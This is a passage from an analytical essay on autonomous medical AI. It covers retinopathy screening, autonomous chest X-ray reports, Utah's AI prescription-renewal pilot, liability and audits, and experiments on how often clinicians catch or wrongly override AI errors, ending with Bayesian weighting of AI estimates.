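In The Blaze's *AI doesn't know you, but a good physician does* (2026), a practising internist objects that Emanuel relies mostly on small observational studies, simulated cases and meta-analyses. The internist asks for placebo-controlled trials, which make little sense for a diagnostician, but is right to ask for evidence about patients' health, because better diagnoses may not improve it. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* reports that an autonomous system called MIRA was correct in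 87.8% of 311 simulated cases, against 78.1% for physicians. But in a Kenyan trial with real patients, AI assistance improved diagnoses without significantly reducing treatment failure.

A clinician writing for Advisory Board (2026) makes a different objection, that medicine does not divide neatly into tasks. The writer recalls intensive-care patients whose data looked stable but who seemed unwell to the clinician at the bedside. This is a good reason not to automate intensive care, but it is a weaker argument against software that looks for one disease in one kind of photograph.

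### Eye screening without an eye specialist

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, often has no symptoms until late, and responds better to early treatment, so people with diabetes need regular checks. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that performs this check in a primary care clinic without a doctor interpreting the images. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells it as LumineticsCore.

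A staff member with brief training takes two photographs of each eye. The software first checks whether they are clear enough and prompts for new ones if they aren't. If it detects more than mild retinopathy, the result is an instruction to refer the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise, the result is a recommendation to test again in 12 months. The specialist examines the referred patient's eyes and decides on treatment, so the AI has no authority beyond the referral.

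The evidence came from a trial of 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The software's results were compared with those of specialist graders, who used more detailed images of the same eyes. The software detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. The investigators had agreed in advance on minimum targets of 85% and 82.5%.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients and 200 have the disease. At those rates, the software would refer about 174 of them and miss 26, and would also refer about 74 people without it. The 26 missed patients would normally wait a year for another test. That delay matters, but many patients with diabetes never see an eye specialist at all. In a 2024 randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes, everyone offered the AI test at a routine clinic visit completed an eye exam within six months, compared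 with 22% of those referred to an eye doctor.

The comparison shows the value of testing people on the spot, which doesn't necessarily require autonomous AI. England's national programme photographs patients' eyes locally and sends the images to human graders, and roughly four in five people invited attend. The case for autonomy is stronger where a health system can't afford enough graders.

Digital Diagnostics carries malpractice insurance for the AI's diagnoses and has said that it accepts liability for them. AMA policy since 2019 has called for developers of autonomous AI to do both. The clinic is still responsible for testing suitable patients and arranging referrals. This is the clearest division of accountability among deployed systems, and it depends on the task being clearly defined. If a patient goes blind from glaucoma after a negative result, the company can reply that it never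 claimed the software checks for glaucoma.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Chest X-rays are among the most common scans, and many of them are normal. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report some of them without a radiologist. When the software classifies an X-ray as normal with high confidence, it issues the report, and it sends all other X-rays to a radiologist. Rajpurkar and Topol describe this way of dividing work, in which the AI and the radiologist each handle whole cases.

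Louis Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested the software on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. It recognised 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays as needing a radiologist, a sensitivity of 99.1%. It missed one of the 617 with a critical finding. In their original reports, the radiologists had identified only about 72% of the abnormal X-rays, although radiologists often leave out findings they consider unimportant.

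This caution limits how much work the software saves. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 8% of all X-rays, normal and abnormal. It also cleared ten abnormal ones, so about one in 13 of the 130 reports made without a radiologist was wrong. The 99.1% figure reflects the same ten errors. There were far more abnormal X-rays than cleared ones, so missing even a small share of the abnormal ones makes a noticeable share of the cleared ones wrong. In a population with fewer abnormalities, such as healthy people having routine checks, the software would clear more X-rays and a smaller share of them would be wrong.

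It is less clear who is accountable for these reports. An injured patient might have a product liability claim against Oxipit if the software was defective. But European radiation law requires every medical X-ray to take place under a practitioner's clinical responsibility, which includes evaluating the result. A hospital using the software therefore needs to name a practitioner as responsible for reports that no practitioner has read. Unless the hospital also gives that person the power to set the threshold and audit the results, they will again be accountable for something they can't control.

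### Doctronic's renewals in Utah

Doctronic's renewal programme is a harder test for this view because it deals with treatment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes a list of about 190 maintenance drugs for long-term conditions. The list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The patient pays $4, according to Medical Economics (2026), and anyone whose request the AI doesn't clear can have a free video visit with a physician. Once the early checks are over, a cleared request goes directly to the pharmacy.

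Accounts of those checks differ. Healthesystems describes a contract under which physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before they go out, then review every decision for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. Fortune (2026) reported 250 advance reviews for each category of medication, followed by reviews of a random 10% sample. Under the first account, 250 renewals spread over 190 drugs would average little more than one per drug. Even if all 250 were for a single type of drug and 1% of its renewals were dangerous, there would be an 8% chance that the reviews included no dangerous ones.

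The evidence that helped launch the pilot came from a different task. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes a company study of urgent-care telehealth cases in which the AI reached the same diagnosis as the clinician four times out of five and a matching treatment plan 99% of the time. Agreement with clinicians on urgent-care cases doesn't show that a system can tell when someone should stop a blood-pressure drug they have taken for years.

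The pilot's own results are more relevant. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that physicians did not approve 9% of the proposed renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in those cases. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second physician then reviewed them. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate. This second review seems to have covered only the cases in which the first physician disagreed with the AI, so it could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also have sent some approvals to a second physician. Utah has started an independent review, and the pilot was still in its first phase about seven months after launch.

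The missing laboratory results are part of a wider gap in the information Doctronic uses. It works mainly from pharmacy records, which show which medicines a patient collected but not their kidney function or blood pressure. The Utah office acknowledges that this information matters most in long-term conditions, which the pilot covers. It still recommended encouraging patients to share their full records, not requiring them to. Pharmacists and covering doctors also often renew prescriptions with limited information, and the office reasoned that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which full records mattered most.

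The office's own memorandum weakens that last point. The office proposed requiring current laboratory values for clopidogrel and two blood thinners, and a recent blood test for the diuretic chlorthalidone. All four drugs were on the list. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the state's medical licensing board asking for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

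Doctronic's malpractice policy for the AI is one of the pilot's main attractions for people who want the maker held accountable. But the Utah office found that, under the company's terms of service, Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and damages were limited to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the limit for most patients would be $200. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals under the pilot. A court might have refused to enforce the original terms, but removing the reviewer does not make the maker accountable if its contract disclaims liability.

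### The AMA's October framework

Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reported that the AMA was adamant in August 2026 that humans must stay in the loop. The framework the AMA released on 13 October is more flexible, tying clinical authority to evidence. It covers agentic AI, software that can carry out a series of steps towards a goal with limited supervision.

Kallur summarises four questions for health care providers. The first is what function the AI performs, for which patients and in what setting. The second is whether the evidence shows that it can do this and what happens if it fails, with a stricter review where failure would be worse. The third is what the AI may do and who oversees it. The fourth is who is accountable, given each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. Providers should keep revisiting the evidence and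 the limits on the AI's authority.

For the retinopathy software, the questions have fairly good answers because the trial tested the same task in the same kind of clinic. For Doctronic, the second question points to a gap, because diagnosing urgent-care patients is a different task from renewing prescriptions. But the framework is voluntary and leaves providers to judge how much evidence is enough, so two hospitals could follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same system.

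### The standoff over agents

Hospitals and AI companies are already arguing about the fourth question. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, describing "a standoff" between health systems and the leading AI laboratories over who will control agents and be responsible for them. Anderson said that the provider is currently liable in most states when something goes wrong with an AI tool. Hospitals are especially worried about agents in high-risk uses and those that leave the hospital's protected systems and expose patient records.

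Digital Diagnostics could accept liability because it knew what its product would do and had measured how often it failed. A laboratory that sells a general-purpose model may not know whether a hospital will use it to book appointments or adjust insulin. The hospital knows the use but can't see how the model works or control when it changes. Each can reasonably argue that the other is better placed to prevent harm. Anderson thinks Doctronic's insurance may be a sign that more technology companies will accept some of the liability, particularly for partly autonomous uses.

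This is easier when the company narrows the task. According to Hindustan Times, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025, gives insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes within targets and limits set by a clinician. In principle, the clinician is accountable for the limits and the company for what the software does within them.

### Failures that an average can hide

Suppose an AI system is correct for 98% of patients in one group and 68% in another, and the second group makes up a tenth of all patients. Its overall accuracy is 95%, higher than that of doctors who are correct 90% of the time in both groups. But patients in the smaller group would be much safer with a doctor. Froomkin and colleagues foresee lawsuits from such patients, who could accept that the AI was better overall and still argue that a human would have diagnosed *them* correctly.

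If the clinic can recognise the group in advance, it can send those patients to a doctor, and overall accuracy rises to about 97%. This is better than using either the AI or the doctors for everyone, which is a good argument for dividing cases. But somebody has to find the group first, and Froomkin and colleagues doubt that a system will do so unless people have told it which groups to compare.

Conditions in the clinic can also differ from those in the trial. When Google tested its retinopathy software in Thailand, nurses often had to take photographs in poorly lit rooms, and the software rejected 21% of the images as unsuitable. Rejecting them was safer than risking a wrong result, but patients with no sign of disease might then have to travel to a specialist.

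Referral thresholds can reduce errors, but they give doctors more work. They are much less useful when the software is confident and wrong, because it then doesn't refer the case. Companies also face commercial pressure to relax them. After physicians judged 31% of the refusals by Doctronic's system to be over-cautious, the company's Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more drugs. That may be sensible, but the earlier results came from the old threshold, so the new one would need its own test.

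### Audits and the power to withdraw authority

Supporters of autonomy reply that audits can find patterns that a doctor reviewing one case at a time would miss. This is true of an audit that compares thousands of results by age, ethnicity or type of camera, but a small random sample is much weaker. Suppose a system renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and five of the renewals are dangerous. An audit of a random 10% has about a 41% chance of including any of them. Auditors would do better to check every renewal of the riskiest drugs and to trace patients who later went to hospital, whether or not the AI had flagged anything.

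An injured patient can also learn from an audit why the system failed and whether it will fail again. Insurance doesn't provide that explanation, though rising premiums may give the maker a reason to reduce errors. The maker holds most of the records needed for this, so an authorisation that relies on the maker's accountability should require the maker to keep them and give them to an outside investigator.

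If the audit finds a serious problem, somebody must be able to take the AI's authority away. Regulators can set the trigger before launch, such as a certain number of missed cases in one group of patients, so that the company can't decide afterwards whether the failures were bad enough. They also need somewhere to send the patients. A hospital that stopped training people to read normal X-rays might have nobody to take the work back, and a clinic that adopted AI eye screening because it had no specialist would again have no way to screen its patients.

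## Whether clinicians catch wrong AI outputs

The four views differ on how often a reviewing clinician notices that the AI is wrong. Someone who thinks clinicians usually notice these errors has a good reason to require review, unless clinicians also reject too many correct outputs.

As before, *e* is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong and *c* the share of those errors that the clinician corrects. The share of correct outputs that the clinician wrongly overrides, *r* in the earlier formula, is *f* here. The error rate after review is

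e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The final error rate combines the AI errors the clinician lets through and the errors the clinician adds by overriding correct outputs. For example, if the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and the clinician corrects 40% of those errors, 3% of cases remain wrong. If the clinician also overrides 3% of the correct outputs, that adds errors in another 2.85% of cases, and the error rate rises from 5% to 5.85%. If the clinician overrides only 1% of the correct outputs, the error rate falls to 3.95%.

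Rearranging the earlier condition, e × c > (1 − e) × f, gives the AI error rate above which a particular reviewer is worth having:

e > f / (c + f)

A reviewer who corrects 40% of an AI's errors but overrides 3% of its correct outputs adds more errors than they remove if the AI is wrong less than about 7% of the time. Patients would then do better without this reviewer, assuming all errors are equally serious.

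### Faulty advice from a chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the original suggestions, while the other half received versions in which the researchers had inserted errors in three of the six cases.

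Three assessors who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The doctors with error-free suggestions averaged 84.9%, and those with some faulty suggestions averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Doctors could choose whether to consult the chatbot, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it.

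The 14 points are an average over six cases, only three of which had faulty advice. If scores on the other three were unaffected, the doctors' scores fell by about 28 points where the chatbot was wrong. No group worked without AI, so the trial cannot show whether faulty advice was worse than no advice. Everyone took the 20-hour course, so the trial also cannot show whether the course helped, but it does show that doctors were still quite prone to error afterward.

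### Real errors with convincing citations

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that looks up dermatology guidelines and textbooks, answers a question and shows the passages it relied on. They planted no errors in its output. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer, and kept or changed their own answer.

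In 48 decisions, the doctor's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. The doctors kept the right answer in 31 of these (65%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

A citation cannot prove a wrong answer, but it can appear to if it is about the right disease or drug. Regulators and developers often treat citations as a way for clinicians to check an AI. In this study, doctors who checked the citation and wrongly concluded that it supported the AI's answer were more likely to abandon a correct answer than doctors who found no support.

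The numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random. Some wrong answers may have been more plausible than others, and a plausible answer could make a doctor judge its citations more favorably and be more willing to adopt the answer. The doctors also answered exam-style questions and had no patient to examine.

### Forty clinicians reading knee scans

In a crossover experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals read the same 200 knee MRI scans twice, once with AI and once without, at least two weeks apart. They were looking for a torn anterior cruciate ligament and also had the patient's history and examination results. The AI displayed a diagnosis and a colour-coded confidence level. Its wrong diagnoses were real errors, not ones inserted for the study. Before starting, the clinicians saw examples of right and wrong AI diagnoses and a warning not to rely on the AI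 when its confidence was low.

With AI, the clinicians made 290 errors in 8,000 readings. In 132 of these (45.5%), the AI was wrong and the clinician had diagnosed the same scan correctly without it. The researchers counted these as automation bias. The AI also helped the clinicians correct 833 readings they had got wrong alone, so it fixed many more errors than it introduced.

The clinicians did not notice the harm. Twenty of them were interviewed afterwards, and all denied that the AI had misled them. The AI misled clinicians most often in a range where its stated confidence was only 25%, despite the warning.

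The 45.5% probably overstates the AI's influence somewhat, because people who read a scan twice don't always give the same answer, even without AI. In 0.8% of readings, clinicians who had been wrong alone were right the second time even though the AI was wrong. The AI presumably didn't help them, so ordinary inconsistency may also explain some of the changes from right to wrong, which made up 1.7% of readings.

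### Not knowing the answer and being talked out of it

A clinician can miss an AI error without automation bias if they would have made the same mistake alone. The counts from the dermatology and knee experiments make it possible to distinguish these misses from those caused by automation bias.

CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the doctors' final answer was right in 31 of those 92, so *c* was 34%. In 44 of the 61 decisions where they did not correct the error, the doctors had already been wrong before they saw CORA's answer. In the other 17, they gave up a correct answer. If they had kept all their correct answers, *c* would have been 52%, and raising it further would have required doctors who knew more dermatology.

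The knee clinicians corrected about 67% of the AI's errors. They were looking for one familiar injury and, on their own, had correctly diagnosed 77% of the scans that the AI got wrong. When they failed to correct an error, they had more often given up a correct diagnosis than never made one.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) shows how easily researchers can confuse the two. In the experiment, thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some.

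When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it about 56% of the time if the suggestion was visible and about 39% of the time if it was hidden. The cases were difficult and pointed people towards the same mistakes as the AI, so automation bias does not explain all of the 56%. The difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance, since the experiment was small. The researchers chose unusually hard cases, and one of them works for the company that makes the assistant.

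### The 2023 experiments and what later work adds

In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

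*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The radiologists did not first rate the same mammograms without the AI, so the results don't show whether those who chose wrongly had changed their minds or would have been wrong anyway.

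Sarah Jabbour and colleagues studied whether explanations help clinicians notice a biased model. Clinicians read nine cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes (HealthDay, 2023). The survey covered hospitals in 13 US states, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The researchers had made some of the models systematically wrong, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

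The biased models reduced clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points compared with no AI. Some clinicians also saw an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. With the biased models, the highlighted parts were often irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have been a warning. These clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops was small enough to be due to chance.

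A coloured patch on an X-ray may not explain much. The later dermatology experiment is a better test of explanations because the doctors could read the cited text, and a misleading citation was still associated with more deference. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports a similar result. When a language model gave a biased answer, physicians' own answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's step-by-step reasoning did not reduce the effect, though the estimates are extremely imprecise. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites another experiment in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

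Newer experiments use real AI errors instead of invented ones, and some record the doctor's judgment before showing the AI's advice. They confirm that wrong advice makes doctors' decisions worse, but suggest that deference alone explains less of this effect than the mammogram figures imply.

### What makes an error easier or harder to catch

Experience helps clinicians catch wrong AI outputs. In the knee experiment, the AI misled specialists on an average of 1.6 scans out of 200, trainees on 3.1 and clinicians from outside sports medicine on 4.5. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found the same tendency in other studies, and also found that more self-confident users followed wrong advice less. Specialists made fewer errors of every kind than the other groups, but the AI had still misled them in 14 of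 the 33 errors they made while using it, about 42%.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI output when it is harder to confirm independently.

Time pressure may make clinicians more likely to miss AI errors, but the experimental evidence is limited. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, argues that automation bias is most dangerous when a reviewer is rushed, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative, and that all three conditions apply to pathologists reading bone marrow samples. Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without time pressure. After seeing the AI's output, the experts changed 7% of their initially correct estimates to wrong ones. Time pressure did not make this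 more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. In the knee experiment, clinicians spent 9.4 seconds on each scan with AI and 14 seconds without it, so they gave themselves less time to catch an error even though nobody was hurrying them.

Rare errors are probably harder to catch than common ones. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The volunteers were not clinicians and had no AI, but a doctor who has seen 500 correct outputs in a row may well check the next one less carefully.

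People's expectations of the AI can also affect whether they catch its errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified simple images by their proportion of dark and light cells. In a key group of images, the AI's advice was wrong. Participants misclassified 29% of these images if they had no information about the AI's accuracy, 20% if they heard that it was correct 80% of the time, and 13% if they heard, equivalently, that it was wrong 20% of the time. However, the AI misled the knee clinicians even though they also had a warning, in the form of a confidence level beside every diagnosis.

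It is less clear whether clinicians should see the AI's output before or after forming their own view. According to *AI Consilium*, a 2026 randomised trial found that both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but an average improvement does not show how many wrong outputs the doctors caught. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested the order with 19 veterinary radiologists in 2022. Those who recorded an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first may therefore raise both *c* and *f*, and which increase matters more depends on how often the AI is wrong.

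### Rejecting outputs that are correct

Under-reliance can do as much damage as automation bias but gets less attention, perhaps because a doctor who wrongly ignores a machine looks like any other doctor who is wrong. In the dermatology experiment, the doctor was wrong at first and CORA was right in 171 decisions. The doctors switched to the right answer in 110 of these and still had a wrong answer in the other 61. They also changed six correct answers to wrong ones, even though the correct answers matched CORA's output. They therefore ended up wrong on 67 of CORA's 644 correct outputs, so *f* was about 10%.

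In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 self-identified nurses and nine self-identified physicians to each accept or reject 21 AI recommendations, 11 of them deliberately wrong. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the correct ones. The researchers recruited them through a paid online panel and did not check their credentials. They also counted 50 missing responses as rejections, which may make the participants look slightly more sceptical than they were.

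On average, the participants trusted the wrong recommendations less than the correct ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones, so a clinician can doubt an output and accept it anyway.

The table shows estimates of *c* and *f* based on four experiments. The last column gives the AI error rate above which the reviewers in these experiments would reduce errors.

| Experiment | AI wrong (*e*) | Errors corrected (*c*) | Correct outputs overridden (*f*) | Error rate after review | Review helps if *e* is above |
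|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 9% | 67% | 0.7% | 3.6% | 1% |
| Dermatology questions | 12.5% | 34% | 10% | 17% | 24% |
| Mammograms, very experienced readers | 30% | 46% | 18% | 29% | 28% |
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers | 30% | 20% | 20% | 38% | 51% |
| Written cases, mostly nurses | 52% | 50% | 16% | 34% | 25% |

The knee clinicians would have been useful reviewers of almost any AI. The dermatologists did better with CORA than alone, but CORA's answers contained fewer errors before the dermatologists reviewed them. The nurses greatly reduced errors, but only because the researchers had made more than half of the recommendations wrong. If the nurses behaved the same way when reviewing an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, they would raise the error rate to about 18%.

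People who saw an AI get almost everything right would probably reject fewer of its correct outputs and accept more of its wrong ones. The nurses' experiment also counted rejecting a wrong recommendation as a success, but in practice somebody still has to find the right diagnosis.

### Alerts and false alarms

Hospitals faced a similar problem long before they used AI, with software that warns doctors about drug interactions and allergies. Karen Nanji and colleagues reported in 2014 that doctors treating outpatients overrode about half of these alerts, and that reviewers considered about half of the overrides they examined appropriate. These were rule-based systems, but the figures show that a high override rate can include both sensible decisions and overrides of warnings that doctors should have heeded.

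*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports survey responses from 65 radiologists who read head scans remotely for a national US practice, with FDA-cleared software that marks suspected bleeds. About half said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them, but only two (3.1%) said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression.

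If clinicians trust an AI only when it agrees with them, it can't correct their mistakes. But their distrust may be reasonable, since fewer than one in five respondents found the frequency of false alarms acceptable. Many attributed these false alarms to harmless calcium deposits or flaws in the image.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 head scans show a bleed, and the software wrongly flags 5% of the other 970, or about 49 scans. A radiologist working alone finds 28 of the bleeds and misses two, both of which the software flags. The radiologist then disagrees with 51 alerts, of which only two are correct. A radiologist who dismissed all 51 would be right 96% of the time but would still miss both bleeds.

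False alarms can have the opposite effect too. In the survey, 31% said that frequent false alerts made them second-guess their decisions, and 32% felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the AI. Only 6% said they looked less carefully at a scan that the AI had marked as negative. The 6% figure deserves some scepticism, since the knee clinicians also denied that the AI had misled them. The survey relied on radiologists' own accounts, and nobody compared their answers with the scans they had read.

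### Whether using AI erodes the skill to check it

Clinicians who would have got a case wrong on their own rarely catch the AI's error, so if using AI gives doctors less practice, as may happen with ECGs, they will eventually become worse at reviewing its outputs. Gitau has the same concern about pathologists who leave routine bone marrow samples to AI.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, began using AI to highlight possible growths. It compares colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one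 adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

That is a drop of about a fifth, among doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex. If AI caused the drop, patients examined without AI were worse off because their doctors had used it on other days.

The study was observational. The researchers did not assign some doctors to use AI and others to go without it for three months, so the study cannot establish that AI was the cause. Critics noted that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Other changes at the centres could also have contributed.

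Some critics doubted that three months was long enough for doctors to lose a skill they had built up over many years. This is a good objection to the word "deskilling", but not necessarily to the finding. The doctors may have got used to a box appearing around each growth and searched less actively when there was none. Such a habit could form quickly and might also disappear quickly, whereas a trainee who never learned to find adenomas alone would have a more lasting problem. Comparing doctors who regularly use AI with similar doctors who don't, over several years, would help to distinguish a temporary habit from a lasting lack of skill.

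### How far the experiments predict practice

In experiments with planted errors, the AI is wrong far more often than most hospitals would accept. The Pakistani doctors who received faulty advice got it in half of their cases, the nurses in just over half, and the radiologists in 30% of the mammograms after the first ten. Such high error rates let researchers learn something from a few dozen participants, but they also make the total harm in these experiments almost useless for estimating the total harm in a hospital.

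*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists read lung samples with an AI, and the researchers added no errors to its outputs. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%). Under the researchers' strict definition, a pathologist lost accuracy by adopting a wrong output in 12 readings, which is 0.2% of all readings but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. In the knee and dermatology experiments, a wrong output lost clinicians a correct answer about 18% of the time.

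Even a harm rate of 0.2% would mean about 230 patients harmed in every 100,000. The comparison also suggests that how often an AI misleads clinicians depends heavily on how often it is wrong, and that clinicians' responses to wrong outputs vary less than the error rate does.

Experiments that plant errors in cases most doctors would get right may also overestimate how often reviewers catch real errors, because real systems tend to fail on cases that people find hard too. Without AI, the dermatologists correctly answered 73% of the questions that CORA got right but only 52% of those it got wrong. For the knee scans, the figures were 88% and 77%.

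Other differences between experiments and clinical work make reviewers look worse than they would at work. Participants in an experiment know that no patient will suffer, and they can't examine anyone, order another test or ask a colleague. They may also assume that the researchers would not show them a bad system. On the other hand, some participants had advantages that few clinicians have at work. The Pakistani doctors had more than 12 minutes for each case, and the nurses found out after every decision whether they had been right.

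The experiments are therefore more useful for showing what affects review than for predicting how many errors it will catch. Inexperienced doctors are probably no harder to mislead in a hospital than in a study, but no hospital can use these figures as its own value of *c*. To measure *c*, a hospital would have to know which of its AI's outputs were wrong, and it often finds out only when a patient comes back.

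## How much weight an AI output should get

A clinician who rejected every output would gain nothing from the AI. To benefit, the clinician also has to know how far to move their own estimate when the AI may be right. The radiologist in the head scan example put the chance of a bleed at 20%, saw the AI's estimate of 80% and settled on the midpoint, 50%. Under fairly ordinary assumptions, that is much too low.

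### The right answer for the head scan

Suppose both estimates are calibrated, meaning that 20% of the scans the radiologist puts at 20% show a bleed, as do 80% of the scans the AI puts at 80%. Suppose also that 10% of all patients sent for such a scan have a bleed. This base rate is the sensible estimate before anyone looks at the scan.

The calculation is easier in odds. The base rate of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, the radiologist's 20% is 1 to 4 (0.25), and the AI's 80% is 4 to 1 (4). If the two estimates rest on independent evidence, we multiply their odds and divide by the base-rate odds, because both estimates already include the base rate and it should count only once:

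0.25 × 4 ÷ (1/9) = 9

Odds of 9 to 1 are a 90% chance. This is higher than either estimate because the radiologist's evidence and the AI's evidence are separate and both point to a bleed. The radiologist's 20% is twice the base rate, so something on the scan made a bleed seem more likely than usual, and the AI's evidence made it much more likely.

If the AI's estimate already reflects everything the radiologist noticed, and more, the radiologist's 20% adds no information and the answer is 80%. Averaging the two estimates gives too low an answer in both cases. A radiologist and an AI looking at the same image usually have partly overlapping evidence, so the answer will often be between 80% and 90%.

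If the radiologist and the AI had independent evidence and half of the patients had bleeds, averaging their estimates would give the right answer. The radiologist's estimate of 20% would then be evidence against a bleed, exactly as strong as the AI's evidence for one.

### Miscalibration and facts the AI lacks

An AI that is calibrated in one hospital may not be in another. Suppose that in the radiologist's hospital, only half of the scans the AI rates as 80% likely to show a bleed actually show one. The AI's odds should then be 1 instead of 4, and the probability of a bleed falls to 69% if the radiologist's evidence is independent of the AI's, or to 50% if the AI's estimate already includes the radiologist's evidence.

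Commercial products differ widely in how often their flags are correct. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran three programs on head scans from an emergency hospital in Stockholm. When the best program flagged a scan, the patient had a bleed 80% of the time, compared with 51% and 54% for the other two. A flag from the best program therefore deserved much more weight. To learn this, the hospital had to count how many flagged patients had bleeds, because a radiologist could not tell from the flags themselves.

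The radiologist may also have information the AI lacks. Suppose a scan from three years ago shows the same bright spot in the same place, and such a match is 20 times as common in patients without a bleed as in patients with one. If the AI's estimate of 80% included all the other evidence, the old scan lowers the odds of a bleed from 4 to 0.2. The radiologist's estimate should then be about 17%, which is below the original 20%.

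| Situation | Right estimate | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | 90% | 1.17 |
| AI's estimate already includes the radiologist's evidence | 80% | 1 |
| AI overconfident, independent evidence | 69% | 0.82 |
| AI overconfident, its estimate includes the radiologist's evidence | 50% | 0.5 |
| Radiologist's estimate already includes the AI's evidence | 20% | 0 |
| Old scan shows the same spot | 17% | −0.06 |

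In every row, the radiologist starts at 20% and sees an AI output of 80%, but the right weight ranges from slightly below 0 to above 1, so no single weight is correct for all clinicians or systems. To decide how far to move from 20%, the radiologist needs to know how often the AI is right at that score in this hospital, what information it used and how common bleeds are among these patients.

### How radiologists combine an AI's estimate with their own

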